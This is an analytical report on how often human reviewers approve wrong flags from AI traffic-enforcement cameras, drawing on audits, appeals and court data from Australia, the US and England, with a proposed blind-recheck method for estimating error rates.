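### When the police pay for mistakes

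In Victoria, the police make the final decision and bear the cost and risk of court proceedings when a driver contests a fine. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office considers this an incentive to decide accurately. Unlike payment per fine, this arrangement can make approving a doubtful image expensive.

The incentive is strongest when drivers are likely to go to court. A wrong fine costs the police nothing if the driver pays it, so they have less reason to worry about people who don't have time to go to court or don't realise that the photograph is wrong. The police also bear the risk of legal costs, while the contractor's reviewers who select the cases do not.

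The contractor has its own accuracy targets, but the state's justice department relies on the contractor's data for some of its 21 performance measures and does not verify them. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office recommended independent checks, and the department accepted the recommendation.

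## Phone and seatbelt cameras: what audits, appeals and courts show

Audits, appeals and court cases give some idea of how often reviewers approve wrong flags from phone and seatbelt cameras. Unlike most of the experiments on complacency and bias, these records concern real drivers and real fines. But agencies collected the figures while running their programs, not to measure how accurate reviewers are. The figures also have different denominators, since some are shares of flags and others are shares of fines, appeals or court cases. Politicians and journalists have quoted several of them as if they were the error rate.

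### Victoria: most flags go no further

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office tracked cases in the state's program from photograph to fine. Between July 2023 and September 2025, cameras on mobile trailers photographed 31,437,979 vehicles, and Victoria Police issued 188,493 fines. About 45% were for mobile devices and 55% for seatbelts. The auditor reports the number of cases at each stage per 1,000 vehicles. Except for the vehicle and fine totals, the other figures in the table are calculated from those rates.

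| Stage | Per 1,000 vehicles | Approximate total | Share that went on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles photographed | 1,000 | 31.4 million | 15% |
| Images flagged by the software | 147 | 4.6 million | 5% |
| Potential offences sent to police | 7 | 220,000 | 86% |
| Fines issued | 6 | 188,493 | – |

The auditor rounded to whole numbers, so the police could have approved anywhere from 80% to 92% of the cases they received.

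Even so, contractors' reviewers reject about nineteen in twenty flags in both Victoria and Queensland, although the two states use different suppliers and Victoria's software seems to flag a much larger share of passing vehicles. Reviewers would not reject so many flags if they had stopped looking or simply trusted the software.

However, a rejection doesn't always mean that the software was wrong. At Jenoptik, Victoria's contractor, one reviewer first checks each flag. A team leader then checks whether the camera session was valid, for example whether the trailer was in the right place. If the session was invalid, Jenoptik rejects the images whatever they show. Two more reviewers independently verify each remaining image and must agree on the outcome. A team leader settles disagreements, and images can go to the police if staff are still unsure.

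Reviewers can also reject what the program calls "low-confidence" images, which may not show clearly whether a driver is holding a phone or something else. Jenoptik gave the auditor a picture of a wallet as an example of what someone could mistake for a phone. Some rejected images therefore probably show real offences that nobody could prove.

Two reviewers verify each image. If they can't see each other's answers, neither can copy the other, though both may still misread the same object. Jenoptik and the police also meet to discuss trends in doubtful images, and Jenoptik uses the police's decisions to improve its procedures. This gives its reviewers more feedback than participants got in many of the experiments, though the feedback is only as accurate as the police's decisions.

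The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines was working as intended and reduced the risk of incorrect fines. According to an appendix to its report, the auditors read documents, interviewed staff, attended demonstrations, and watched reviewers at work on Jenoptik's premises. The appendix does not mention rechecking a sample of issued fines. The conclusion is therefore good evidence that the agencies follow a sensible procedure, but weaker evidence of how accurate its results are. Reviewers may also take more care than usual when an auditor is watching.

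As in Queensland, a low error rate could still produce many wrong fines. If 4.4 million of Victoria's flags showed no offence and the whole chain of reviewers stopped a hypothetical 99.9% of them, the remaining 0.1% would be 4,400 wrong fines, about 2.3% of all fines issued.

The state would also have trouble linking any change in errors to a change in the software. In March 2024, its justice department approved a software update, which Jenoptik tried on two cameras. The department has no records of what happened after May, and it could not be certain which version the cameras were running until it approved another one in December 2025.

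### Athens: unconfirmed figures from a pilot

A pilot in Athens became known for absurd mistakes, including the fine for scratching an ear and those reported in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026). Figures said to have leaked in spring 2026 suggest that reviewers there rejected most flags too. Of 13,000 flags, reviewers had examined 5,500 and upheld 400, or about 7% of those examined. About 3,800 of the rejections were reportedly for legal reasons. Excluding those, reviewers upheld 400 of 1,700 flags, or about 24%.

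The figures attributed to the authorities are quite different. They list 2,453 fines and 420 objections, of which the authorities accepted 52. On those numbers, 12% of objections succeeded, cancelling about 2% of all fines. The two sets can't describe the same cases, because there are six times as many fines as upheld flags. They may cover different dates or offences. Both sets are unconfirmed, so Victoria's audited figures are much better evidence that reviewers reject flags in large numbers.

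### New South Wales: more fines than flags

New South Wales began fining drivers for camera-detected seatbelt offences in July 2024. In the first year, the software flagged 85,328 potential offences and 72,104 fines followed, according to parliamentary data cited in *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* (Collis, 2026). Reviewers therefore appear to have rejected about 15.5% of flags, a far smaller share than in Victoria.

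But the same article says that the state issued more than 126,000 seatbelt fines in the 2024–25 financial year, the first year of enforcement. Fines can't outnumber flags if both figures cover the same cases, so the two figures must use different periods or definitions.

The number of flags is also surprisingly small. According to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*, the cameras checked 140 million vehicles in those twelve months. If the software flagged only 85,328 of them, that would be about one vehicle in 1,640, whereas the software in Victoria flags about one in seven for phones and seatbelts combined. An earlier round of review had probably already removed most of the flags, leaving 85,328 for the final reviewers. Their approval rate of about 84.5% would then be close to the final-stage rates in Queensland and Victoria, and the 15.5% rejection rate would greatly understate how often reviewers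 in New South Wales reject the software's flags.

Human reviewers rejected these cases before a fine went out. McCowen (2026), in *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines*, also misreads the figure, but in the other direction, by offering it as evidence that the state wrongly accused thousands of drivers.

McCowen also reports that New South Wales scrapped 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5% of the total, because the technology had wrongly flagged drivers. This would be the most useful figure available on wrong phone fines, but the article gives no source for it. Less than three months earlier, Collis wrote on the same news site that the state had not released data on how many camera fines it later withdrew. The state could have released the data in between, but readers would still need to know why it cancelled the fines before blaming the software for all of them.

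In July 2026, the motoring site WhichCar reported that Transport for NSW had proposed removing the human check, so that software would handle the whole process from photograph to penalty notice. The proposal had not yet gone to the state government for discussion. On the parliamentary figures, removing the check would have turned another 13,224 flags into seatbelt fines in the first year. Some of those drivers had probably committed an offence that the photograph didn't prove, but others had presumably done nothing wrong. If the 85,328 cases had already been through an earlier round of review, removing every human check would have added far more than 13,224 fines.

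Elsewhere, the official figures are mostly counts of flags or fines. South Australia Police's *mobile phone detection camera fines six month update* reports 64,454 warning letters in the first three months of phone-camera operation, followed by 46,476 fines in the first six months of enforcement. These totals don't show how much careful review took place.

The British trial has the same problem. Musa reports 11,144 potential seatbelt offences and 1,163 potential phone offences in Birmingham, and 6,081 and 757 in Wolverhampton. If reviewers upheld 5% of these, as contractors in Queensland and Victoria do, about 960 cases would remain. If they upheld 84.5%, as reviewers apparently did in New South Wales, about 16,200 would. Whether the results are as "shocking" as the mayor called them depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

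### Western Australia: appeals against seatbelt fines

Western Australia has the most informative appeal figures. Its new cameras began issuing fines on 8 October 2025, after eight months of public education. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers*, drivers received 12,288 fines for phone offences, 10,285 for seatbelt offences and 9,282 for speeding in the first month.

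The appeal figures cover only seatbelt fines. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*, written for the news agency AAP, that the state issued more than 53,000 of these fines in about six months and withdrew about 2,050. WhichCar, citing The West Australian newspaper, gives exact counts of 53,890 fines up to 17 April 2026, 3,381 requests for review and 2,043 withdrawals. The state therefore withdrew 3.8% of the seatbelt fines and 60% of those that drivers challenged.

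The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, pointed out that the state had withdrawn less than 4% of fines, and told ABC Radio that "the vast majority of fines are accurate". But critics took the 60% figure as a sign that the system was unreliable.

The figures don't support either conclusion. The minister's argument relies on every unchallenged fine being correct, but about 94% of fines went unchallenged. The state's transport department says an official assesses each image before the fine goes out, and again if the driver asks for a review. Otherwise, there is apparently no second assessment. Drivers may have paid because they were guilty, or because they were busy, couldn't tell from the photograph, or didn't expect to win.

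The critics' argument has the opposite flaw. Drivers who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, so the 60% figure can't be applied to drivers who don't ask.

The withdrawals also include an unknown number of fines that were factually correct. Whitby said the state had waived some of the fines of people caught several times in quick succession, because they "simply weren't aware of the technology", according to CarExpert's *state waives over 1 million in fines from ai assisted road safety*. The reviewers may have read every photograph of those drivers correctly. But WhichCar later described the 2,000 or so withdrawn fines as "incorrectly issued".

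In Western Australia, a driver can be fined because a passenger is wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, and many of the state's seatbelt fines are issued for this reason. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, a press release from the state's opposition, Freeman (2026) says that a significant number of the withdrawn fines concerned passengers, including children and people with disabilities. If a child had slipped the sash under an arm, the photograph would be accurate, and the dispute would be about whether the driver should pay.

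New South Wales has a similar mix of cases. The NSW Government reports that 88% of its seatbelt-camera fines in the first year were for wearing the belt incorrectly, and that nearly two-thirds of these went to drivers whose passengers were not buckled up properly. Reviewers of seatbelt flags therefore spend much of their time judging where a strap lies across someone's body, which can be harder than seeing whether there is a belt at all. Seatbelt figures may be a poor guide to phone fines.

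Western Australia's withdrawal rate has also risen. WhichCar reported in September 2026 that the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and that drivers had overturned about 5,700, or 7%. Roughly 27,000 of those fines and 3,700 of the withdrawals had come since April.

Reviewers did not necessarily get worse. The first figure was bound to be too low, because a driver fined in mid-April could hardly have completed a review by 17 April. News of successful appeals may also have encouraged more people to challenge their fines. To compare periods, the state would have to follow all the fines from a particular month until the deadline for challenging them had passed.

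The number of fines continues to grow. Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) reports that Western Australia's cameras led to fines for 300,000 drivers in twelve months, evidently including fines for offences other than seatbelts. Four more fixed cameras were due to start issuing fines on 1 December 2026. 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) reports that the Seatbelt Advocacy Group compared the technology to Robodebt, the federal government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The comparison leaves out the official who is supposed to assess every image, but it fits the position of a driver who has to disprove an accusation that began with software.

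In April, Whitby said that the Road Safety Commissioner would review fines across the state, including those from the new cameras. The review can show how many fines were wrong only if the commissioner rechecks photographs that nobody has challenged.

### What happens in court

A court can examine a fine more thoroughly than an internal review can, but few fines reach court. The most detailed figures come from Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 1407* (2022), a minister's written answer about the first thirteen months of camera enforcement. Queensland issued 56,342 seatbelt fines in that time, and about 1,265 (2.2%) went to court. These fines made up 953 cases because some drivers had several.

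| Outcome by 2 December 2022 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Guilty | 347 |
| Withdrawn by the prosecution | 335 |
| Not guilty | 2 |
| Still in progress | 269 |

The fines can look almost perfect or very weak, depending on which cases are counted. Drivers won two of the 349 cases that ended in a verdict, or 0.6%. Prosecutors had abandoned another 335 cases, or 49% of the 684 that were finished.

The answer does not explain why the cases were withdrawn. Prosecutors may have doubted the photographs, accepted a medical exemption, or decided that a case wasn't worth a hearing. An opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Queensland’s seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, complains that prosecutors dropped cases at the last minute, so defendants couldn't recover their costs and the court didn't hear complaints about the detection system. The article is openly critical and can't account for all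 335 withdrawals. Still, if prosecutors tend to drop their weakest cases, the acquittal rate will be low even if many fines were wrong.

Similarly, WhichCar reported in September 2026 that Western Australian police had dropped hundreds of seatbelt cases because they had trouble proving that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said there was "no reasonable prospect" of conviction in such cases when drivers offered reasonable defences, but warned that this did not mean everyone could make up a story.

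The exact number of dropped cases is uncertain. Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokesperson, asked the police minister how many cases prosecutors had abandoned. She says the minister replied that the question was too complex to answer. Her press release is partisan, but Blanch's comments support its central claim that prosecutors have been dropping cases. These cases are weak evidence of how well reviewers read photographs, because a photograph can show where a passenger's belt was but not what the driver knew about it.

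The clearest example of a purely legal problem comes from the Australian Capital Territory, which started using its cameras for seatbelt offences in November 2025 although the legal document authorising them mentioned only phones. WhichCar reported that this put about 13,000 fines in doubt. Access Canberra, the agency responsible, said the mistake affected whether a court would admit the photographs as evidence, not whether they were accurate. If it had cancelled all the fines, the withdrawal rate would have been close to 100% even if reviewers had never misread an image.

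Access Canberra also said that courts had upheld all 20 of the seatbelt offences that drivers had contested, but 20 is a small sample. Even if one in ten contested fines were wrong and the courts caught every wrong one, there would be about a 12% chance of all 20 being upheld.

Individual rulings show more about the kinds of mistake that get through. A court in New South Wales dismissed a phone case against a driver photographed by a camera on the Pacific Motorway in June 2025. Cardinal (2026) reports in *'Unreliable'* that the court accepted the prosecution had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that he was touching his phone. McCowen describes what appears to be the same case and adds that the phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel. Both accounts rely on the driver's lawyer, Avinash Singh, who said the state's own photographs clearly showed his client was not touching the phone.

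If Singh is right, the software and the reviewer both correctly detected a phone but misjudged whether the driver was using it illegally. The Brisbane driver whose phone was in a windscreen mount had a similar experience. But two cases are too few to show how common this mistake is, and a not-guilty verdict means only that the prosecution didn't prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

Singh also says that in recent cases the software has mistaken objects such as wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. As a defence lawyer, he sees a biased sample of fines, because drivers whose photographs clearly show an offence have little reason to hire a lawyer. His examples are still useful as a list of objects that both the software and a reviewer can mistake for phones.

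Seatbelt cases can depend on the quality of the image. Guessing Headlights' *Woman Wins Year-Long Court Battle Fighting Unfair Seatbelt Ticket*, which retells a television report, describes an Australian family who argued that a black-and-white photograph did not prove how a passenger had worn a belt. They won after a year, but fighting the fine of roughly A$1,200 had cost more than A$6,000. Most people would have paid the fine, which is one reason court cases are an unrepresentative sample.

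### Why none of these percentages is the error rate

The share of fines that were wrong has two components, because some of those fines are challenged and others are not:

w = a × x + (1 − a) × y

The share of all fines that were wrong depends on how many fines drivers challenged, and on the share that were wrong among challenged and unchallenged fines. In Western Australia's first six months, drivers challenged 3,381 of 53,890 fines, or 6.3%. The appeal results give a rough idea of the share of challenged fines that were wrong, but there are no data on unchallenged fines.

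The table shows how much the result depends on why officials withdrew fines. In the second column, every withdrawn fine is counted as wrong. In the third, only half are, on the assumption that officials withdrew the rest out of leniency or for some other reason unrelated to the facts. Both columns are based on the assumption that officials were right to refuse the other 1,338 requests.

| Share of unchallenged fines that were wrong | All fines that were wrong, if every withdrawal corrected an error | All fines that were wrong, if half the withdrawals did |
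|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 13.2% | 11.3% |

The number of fines ranges from about 1,000 to about 7,100. Unchallenged fines outnumber challenged ones by fifteen to one, so a small change in y makes a large difference. More detail about the appeals would narrow the gap between the columns but would not show which row is right.

The true share of wrong fines could therefore be below the 3.8% withdrawal rate if many fines were withdrawn out of leniency and nearly all the drivers who paid were guilty. It could also be several times higher.

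The other percentages have similar limits. The share of flags that reviewers reject doesn't measure how many wrong flags they approve. The share of court cases that drivers win depends on who can afford to go to court and which cases prosecutors drop.

An agency can still use these percentages as warnings. For instance, a sudden increase in withdrawals from one camera could reveal a fault. But a steady, low percentage does not prove that the reviewers are accurate, because drivers would also win few challenges if reviewers had approved wrong flags that looked unusually convincing.

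In February 2025, Queensland MP Michael Berkman asked the transport minister for the seatbelt software's false positive and false negative rates in tests, and for the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The minister's reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), gave none of these rates. The minister explained that the contractor handles both the software's classification and the first human review, and referred the matter to the treasurer. Berkman put much the same question to the treasurer in April, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice* (2025).

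The government did not publish the results of those tests, which covered only the software. The results would not have shown the share of wrong fines, because that also depends on how reviewers handle the software's flags.

### How to estimate the number of wrong fines

The most direct way to fill the gap is to take a random sample of issued fines and have people judge the photographs again without knowing the earlier decisions. None of the Australian figures above comes from such a test.

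The sample has to come from all fines, including those that drivers paid without complaint. Fines for phones, drivers' belts and passengers' belts should have separate samples, since reviewers may judge one type well and another badly. The assessors should not know what the software flagged, what earlier reviewers decided, or whether the driver challenged the fine.

If every photograph in the test had led to a fine, the assessors would soon expect an offence in every one. The test should also include rejected images, mixed in at random. An agency would have to collect these promptly, before they are deleted. Victoria allows its justice department and Jenoptik to keep images for monitoring for up to six months if they show no offence, but Queensland's contractor deletes the images its reviewers reject.

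Two assessors should independently judge whether each photograph shows an offence, doesn't show one, or is inconclusive. A third person could settle disagreements. Inconclusive photographs should be reported separately, because a fine based on one is unsafe even if the driver was guilty.

The test would not need to be very large. Suppose assessors rechecked 2,000 fines and judged 40 of them, or 2%, to be wrong. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.7%. For Western Australia's 53,890 seatbelt fines, that would mean roughly 800 to 1,500 wrong ones, a much narrower range than the appeal figures allow. If assessors found no errors in a sample of 300, the agency could be reasonably confident that the rate was below about 1%.

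It would also cost little. If two assessors each spent a minute on every photograph, they would need about 67 hours in total to judge 2,000 fines, plus some time for rejected images and disagreements. By comparison, the Victorian Auditor-General's Office spent eleven months and A$780,000 on its audit, which also covered camera locations, privacy and road safety.

The assessors would make mistakes too. If s is the share of wrong fines they recognise, f is the share of correct fines they mistakenly reject, and r is the share of the whole sample they reject, then the true share of wrong fines is

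w = (r − f) / (s − f)

For example, if assessors reject 80% of wrong fines, 1% of correct ones and 3% of the sample overall, the estimated share of wrong fines is (3% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 2.5%. The correction matters most when wrong fines are rare, because mistaken rejections can then make up much of the total.

To find s and f, the agency needs photographs whose contents it knows for certain. It could have volunteers drive past a camera on a closed road, some holding phones and others holding wallets or scratching their heads, and add the pictures to the test. Without these pictures, if the original reviewer and both assessors all mistook a wallet for a phone, the agency would count the fine as correct.

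## Bus lanes, speed limits, number plates and penalties: errors the reviewed image does not show

Some errors would remain even after a careful recheck of the photographs. An image can show a car standing in a bus lane without showing that its driver is about to turn into a garage. Another can clearly show an offence while a computer elsewhere applies the wrong penalty. A reviewer will probably approve both images, however closely they look.

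If a lawful stop and an unlawful one look identical on video, reviewers will approve the same share of flags for each. In signal detection theory, this means their sensitivity (d′) is zero. A stricter reviewer, or a second one, will reject more flags for lawful stops, but will also reject more for unlawful stops at the same rate. Reviewers can tell the two apart only with more information.

One way to tell missing information from complacency is to imagine giving the reviewer's file to a careful colleague with unlimited time. If the colleague would catch the mistake, complacency, automation bias or haste may explain why the reviewer didn't. Otherwise, the reviewer lacked information or the error lay outside the review. The evidence for the road enforcement cases below comes mostly from official statements and news reports, which rarely describe what reviewers had on their screens.

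### Legal parking in New York

The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York City's buses, uses cameras behind bus windscreens to catch drivers who block bus lanes. Software from Hayden AI detects vehicles ahead of the bus and flags any that appear to have stopped where they shouldn't. Someone at the city's transport department is then supposed to watch each video before issuing a ticket, according to Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*.

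In 2024 it emerged that cameras on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, had produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* reports that more than 870 of them went to legally parked vehicles. Later figures from Rose are rounder but add up to the same total, with about 800 tickets caused by a "programming error" and about 3,000 issued during what should have been a 60-day warning period.

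The MTA blamed errors in the map of the kerb and in the timing of the warnings. Legal parking zones interrupt the M79 bus lane, and nobody had programmed the cameras to ignore vehicles parked there. The system also began fining drivers while both routes were still in their warning phase. A Hayden AI executive told Rose that the configuration was at fault, not the AI. That may be true, since the software could have recognised each parked car correctly but checked its position against a faulty map.

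Only the 870 or so tickets for legally parked vehicles were clearly wrong. Most of the other drivers may well have blocked a bus lane, but they should have received a warning.

Watching the video for longer would not have helped reviewers catch the warning-period tickets. They needed to know when fines were due to start on each route, which no picture of a car can show. The tickets for legally parked cars are less clear-cut. One driver, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the picture on his summons showed his car stopping short of the line, and NBC New York agrees that it shows the car squarely inside a legal zone. A careful reviewer who knew the parking rules on that street could have rejected the ticket.

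Complacency could therefore explain some of the 870 approvals, but so could unfamiliarity with the street or lack of time. The city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together produce more than 40,000 violations a day, and the transport department says that a person reviews every one. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day, which would require more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. The department declined to tell NBC New York how many reviewers it has, or how they missed hundreds of wrong tickets.

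George Han, a dermatologist, helped expose the errors. He received about a dozen tickets, three of them in one day, and contested them in court with little success. After he went to a local television station, he received letters of apology. The MTA says it has reversed all the mistaken tickets and is refunding anyone who paid.

Han's dozen tickets show how a configuration fault repeats. A faulty map flags the same driver every time he uses the same legal space, whereas a reviewer who misreads one blurred photograph may well get the next one right. The 3,800 tickets were less than 1% of the roughly 530,000 that the MTA says its bus cameras had issued since 2019, but they all came from two routes, so the error rate there must have been much higher.

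A system fault caused all of these errors. Reviewers most likely approved the warning-period tickets because they lacked information, but better checking might have stopped at least some of the other errors.

New York has since extended camera enforcement to offences that depend even more on context. Streetsblog New York City's *ACE In The Hole* (2025) reports more than 400,000 tickets in five months under a new power to fine drivers who double-park on bus routes or park in bus stops. The MTA lets drivers stop briefly in a bus lane or at a bus stop to pick up or drop off passengers, and enter a bus lane to make the next right turn. A short video may end before the passenger gets in or the car turns.

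Multiple recordings can supply some of the missing context. MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, June 12*, a 2026 announcement, describes cameras on multiple buses capturing a violation before city employees review it. If two buses pass the same stationary car several minutes apart, its driver is probably not just dropping someone off.

### A garage door in Los Angeles

Los Angeles also uses Hayden AI's cameras, and a dispute there depends on what a car did just after a bus passed. Silva (2026) first reported it for the local station FOX 11 in *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*, and Song (2026) relays the details in *LA Bus Lane Camera Ticket*. On 24 September 2026, Chris Orsi and Sarah Haruko were trying to enter a parking garage near Sixth and Spring Streets. They say they pulled into the bus lane and waited for a pedestrian to pass and the garage door to open.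 A bus drove by and its camera recorded them as stopped. A notice for $293 arrived about a week later.

The city's video shows a stationary car in a bus lane. The couple's dashcam shows the car entering the garage immediately after the bus passed.

The system has two cameras, one that detects vehicles and lane lines and another that records the number plate (LA Metro, 2025). A traffic officer at the city's transport department verifies the image before issuing a ticket. According to LA Metro's *Our bus lane enforcement (BLE) program started November 1*, the file contains video, photographs, the plate, the time and the location.

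Nobody has yet established that the ticket was wrong. Song explains that California law permits drivers to enter a bus lane to turn right, or to enter or leave the road, under certain conditions, unless signs or barriers forbid it. The city has to decide how that applies to a car waiting for a garage door. The couple have contested the ticket, and the city has told them a review could take six to eight months.

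If they are right, missing information explains the approval better than complacency does. An officer can't see a car turn into a garage if the recording ends before the turn. But the recording may still have shown clues that an attentive officer would have noticed, such as an indicator light or a garage entrance beside the car.

Other drivers have complained on social media about fines for brief stops, including one who was waiting to make a legal right turn. These complaints can't show how common the problem is. Streetsblog Los Angeles' *L.A. Bus Lane Enforcement Camera Citations Generated Nearly $20 Million Last Year* (2026) reports 115,890 tickets in 2025, and The Basin's *LA’s bus lane cameras issued $42.8 million in fines last year* reports 146,184 in the year to June 2026. Both figures cover all tickets issued, including any the city later dismissed.

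The Basin also mapped the tickets. Sixth Street, where the couple stopped, has had roughly 20,000 tickets per mile since the program began, about twice the rate on Wilshire Boulevard. Drivers may block the lane more often there, the street may have more garage entrances, or more buses with cameras may run along it. The site warns that its map depends partly on where those buses run. Comparing ticket locations with driveway locations would help separate these explanations.

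The city's DASH shuttle buses will soon carry the cameras too. Warnings were due to begin in November 2026 and $293 tickets on 2 January 2027, according to *DASH Buses to Begin Bus Stop/Bus Lane Camera Enforcement Next Week* (Linton, 2026).

### Variable speed limits in England

A speed camera can measure a car's speed correctly and still flag an innocent driver if it is using the wrong speed limit. On some English motorways and major roads, electronic signs change the limit as traffic changes, and the cameras must update to match. In December 2025, National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, admitted that a slight delay between cameras and signs had led some cameras to detect drivers as speeding after the limit had changed (*Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly*, 2025).

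A driver might pass a sign showing 60 mph at 58 mph, moments before it changes to 40 and the next camera applies the new limit. A car at that speed covers about 260 metres in ten seconds, so even a short mismatch between the limit the driver saw and the one the camera enforces can catch someone who obeyed every sign they saw. A camera could also keep enforcing a lower limit after the signs had lifted it.

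Transport minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that the fault had produced about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, out of about 6 million on the same cameras (Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*). That is about one in 2,300. An activation is only the camera's detection, and many never lead to a penalty. Lord Hendy, another transport minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that the number of drivers affected was considerably lower (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

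Police officers checked these cases: the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* explains that the police examine the cameras' evidence and decide whether to prosecute. If the car, the plate and the measured speed were all correct, the officer still needed to know exactly what the sign had displayed when the driver passed it. Without that record, even a careful officer with unlimited time would have approved the case.

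Officers were also unlikely to notice a pattern. An official review by Tracey Westall, quoted in Ames (2026), *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, found that the fault was believed to affect 154 cameras in 22 police areas. That averages about 17 wrong activations per camera over the whole period, and perhaps two a month for each police force.

A fault concentrated in a few cameras should be easier to find. In Ireland, defects in two fixed cameras invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences, according to *C&AG* (Cunningham, 2026), a news report on the state auditor's work. The Irish cases came from far fewer cameras than the English ones, though the totals aren't directly comparable because the Irish figure counts offences and the English one counts activations.

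In England, a driver's challenge to a speeding case on the M5 motorway led to the discovery. National Highways told the government about an anomaly there on 10 September 2025, and ministers learned on 13 October that the problem was national. Four days later, National Highways told its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police.

Westall's review found that National Highways first heard of an issue in January 2025, eight months before it told the government. It identified ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control, and criticised the company for its limited use of data and its wrong assumptions about the cause and scale. Ames is openly hostile to the company, but these criticisms come from the review. According to the Department for Transport's *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*, Westall is a non-executive director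 of the department, so not a complete outsider.

A system fault caused the wrong activations, and missing information best explains why the police approved them. Complacency better describes what happened at National Highways from January 2025, when the company knew of a possible failure but was slow to find out how far it extended. Information that would have exposed the errors evidently existed, because the company later developed a data check to prevent wrong prosecutions.

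The government promised to refund wrongly fined drivers, remove their penalty points and correct any wrong prosecutions. Drivers who can show other costs, such as from losing a licence, can approach National Highways. Police chiefs also told forces to cancel cases in progress from the cameras, whether or not the fault had affected them. Lightwood told Parliament that this meant cancelling tens of thousands of places on speed awareness courses and dropping thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of these drivers had presumably been speeding, so there were many times more withdrawals than errors.

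The fault eventually stopped the cameras being used for enforcement. *Speed camera go-slow continues* (Ames, 2026) reports that it had still not been fixed in October 2026. The following month, ministers revealed that tests had found a potential further problem from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the official certification for enforcement equipment. *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026) reports that this in effect made them unusable for catching speeding drivers.

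### Number-plate alerts

A number-plate reader turns a photograph of a plate into text, looks for that text on a list of wanted vehicles, and alerts the police if it finds a match. Before stopping anyone, an officer should compare the photograph with the text to see whether the software misread a character. The officer should also consult the list or whoever maintains it to find out whether the vehicle is still wanted, since a photograph can't show that the owner recovered a stolen car last week.

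Police in Roseville, California, analysed 1,427 alerts issued in 2023 and 2024 by number plate cameras from Flock Safety, a large American supplier. They found that 71% of the alerts, or about 1,010, stemmed from incorrect readings. The figure comes from city records that Business Insider obtained, according to Carscoops' *This City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10*.

The 71% is a share of alerts, not of all plates read, and a misread plate normally matches nothing on the list and causes no alert. Since wanted cars are rare, even a very accurate reader can produce mostly wrong alerts. For example, if a million cars pass, and the reader correctly identifies 40 wanted ones but wrongly matches one in every 10,000 of the rest, it will produce about 140 alerts, of which about 100, or 71%, are wrong. These numbers are invented, and calculating Roseville's real rate would require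 the total number of plates its cameras read.

Roseville may also be unusual. Flock says the city asked for rear-facing cameras placed higher and farther from traffic than the company normally recommends, and that the city used older hardware. Flock has an interest in treating the results as an exception, but distance and angle do make plates harder to read.

The human check seems to have worked. Roseville says that none of the wrong alerts, about 1,010 in all, led to a traffic stop or an arrest, because its officers must verify the plate independently before acting. If the city's records are complete, this is encouraging evidence from road enforcement that officers don't automatically follow a machine. Officers who know that most alerts are wrong have good reason to check, but they may also dismiss some correct alerts, and the published account gives no figure for those.

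Misreads can affect the same driver repeatedly. In Roseville, the software kept mistaking one driver's car for a stolen one because it read a 9 as an 8. If officers missed such a mistake 1% of the time, a driver who triggered 50 alerts would have about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful stop.

Officers elsewhere have failed to catch misread plates, and Carscoops says it has covered many such cases. *'Enduring indignity'* (Unruh, 2026) reports a study that also found plate-reader failures cause drivers serious trouble. Roseville's record therefore can't be taken as typical of what happens after a wrong alert.

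A system fault best explains a misread plate. If an officer then stops the car, complacency, automation bias or haste is a more likely explanation than it was for the English speed cameras, because the photograph usually shows the right plate. If the stop results from an out-of-date entry on the list, missing information is the better explanation, unless the officer skipped a check that would have revealed the error.

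Misidentification can also lead to a fine for the wrong person. A school bus camera in Miami-Dade, Florida, recorded a scooter illegally passing the stopped bus, and a $225 ticket went to Ray Shover, who lived in another county and owned no scooter. The television station FOX 35 took up his case and found that the plate in the photograph was unclear. The sheriff's office cancelled the ticket after the station made enquiries. In this case, a closer look at the photograph should have been enough to prevent the error, since an unreadable plate is a reason to reject a case even when the offence is obvious.

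### Queensland's double demerit points

In Queensland, a driver could receive the wrong penalty even when reviewers judged the photograph correctly. Drivers there can lose their licences if they collect too many demerit points for traffic offences, and a second phone or seatbelt offence within a year can bring double points. Between 1 November 2021 and 31 August 2023, the state wrongly gave double points to 1,842 drivers for seatbelt offences after cameras detected passengers without seatbelts, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS).

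Mark Bailey, the transport minister, attributed the error to a design fault "solely in the application of double demerit points in specific circumstances". He said that the state had recorded all the offences correctly and issued the right financial penalties. On that account, all 1,842 drivers received the correct fine but too many demerit points.

The consequences varied, and ACS gives a figure for each group.

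| Consequence | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspended from driving | 121 |
| Interstate or overseas licence holders barred from driving in Queensland | 11 |
| Placed on good-behaviour terms | 632 |
| Other Queensland drivers sanctioned for the seatbelt offences | 1,036 |
| Never licensed | 42 |
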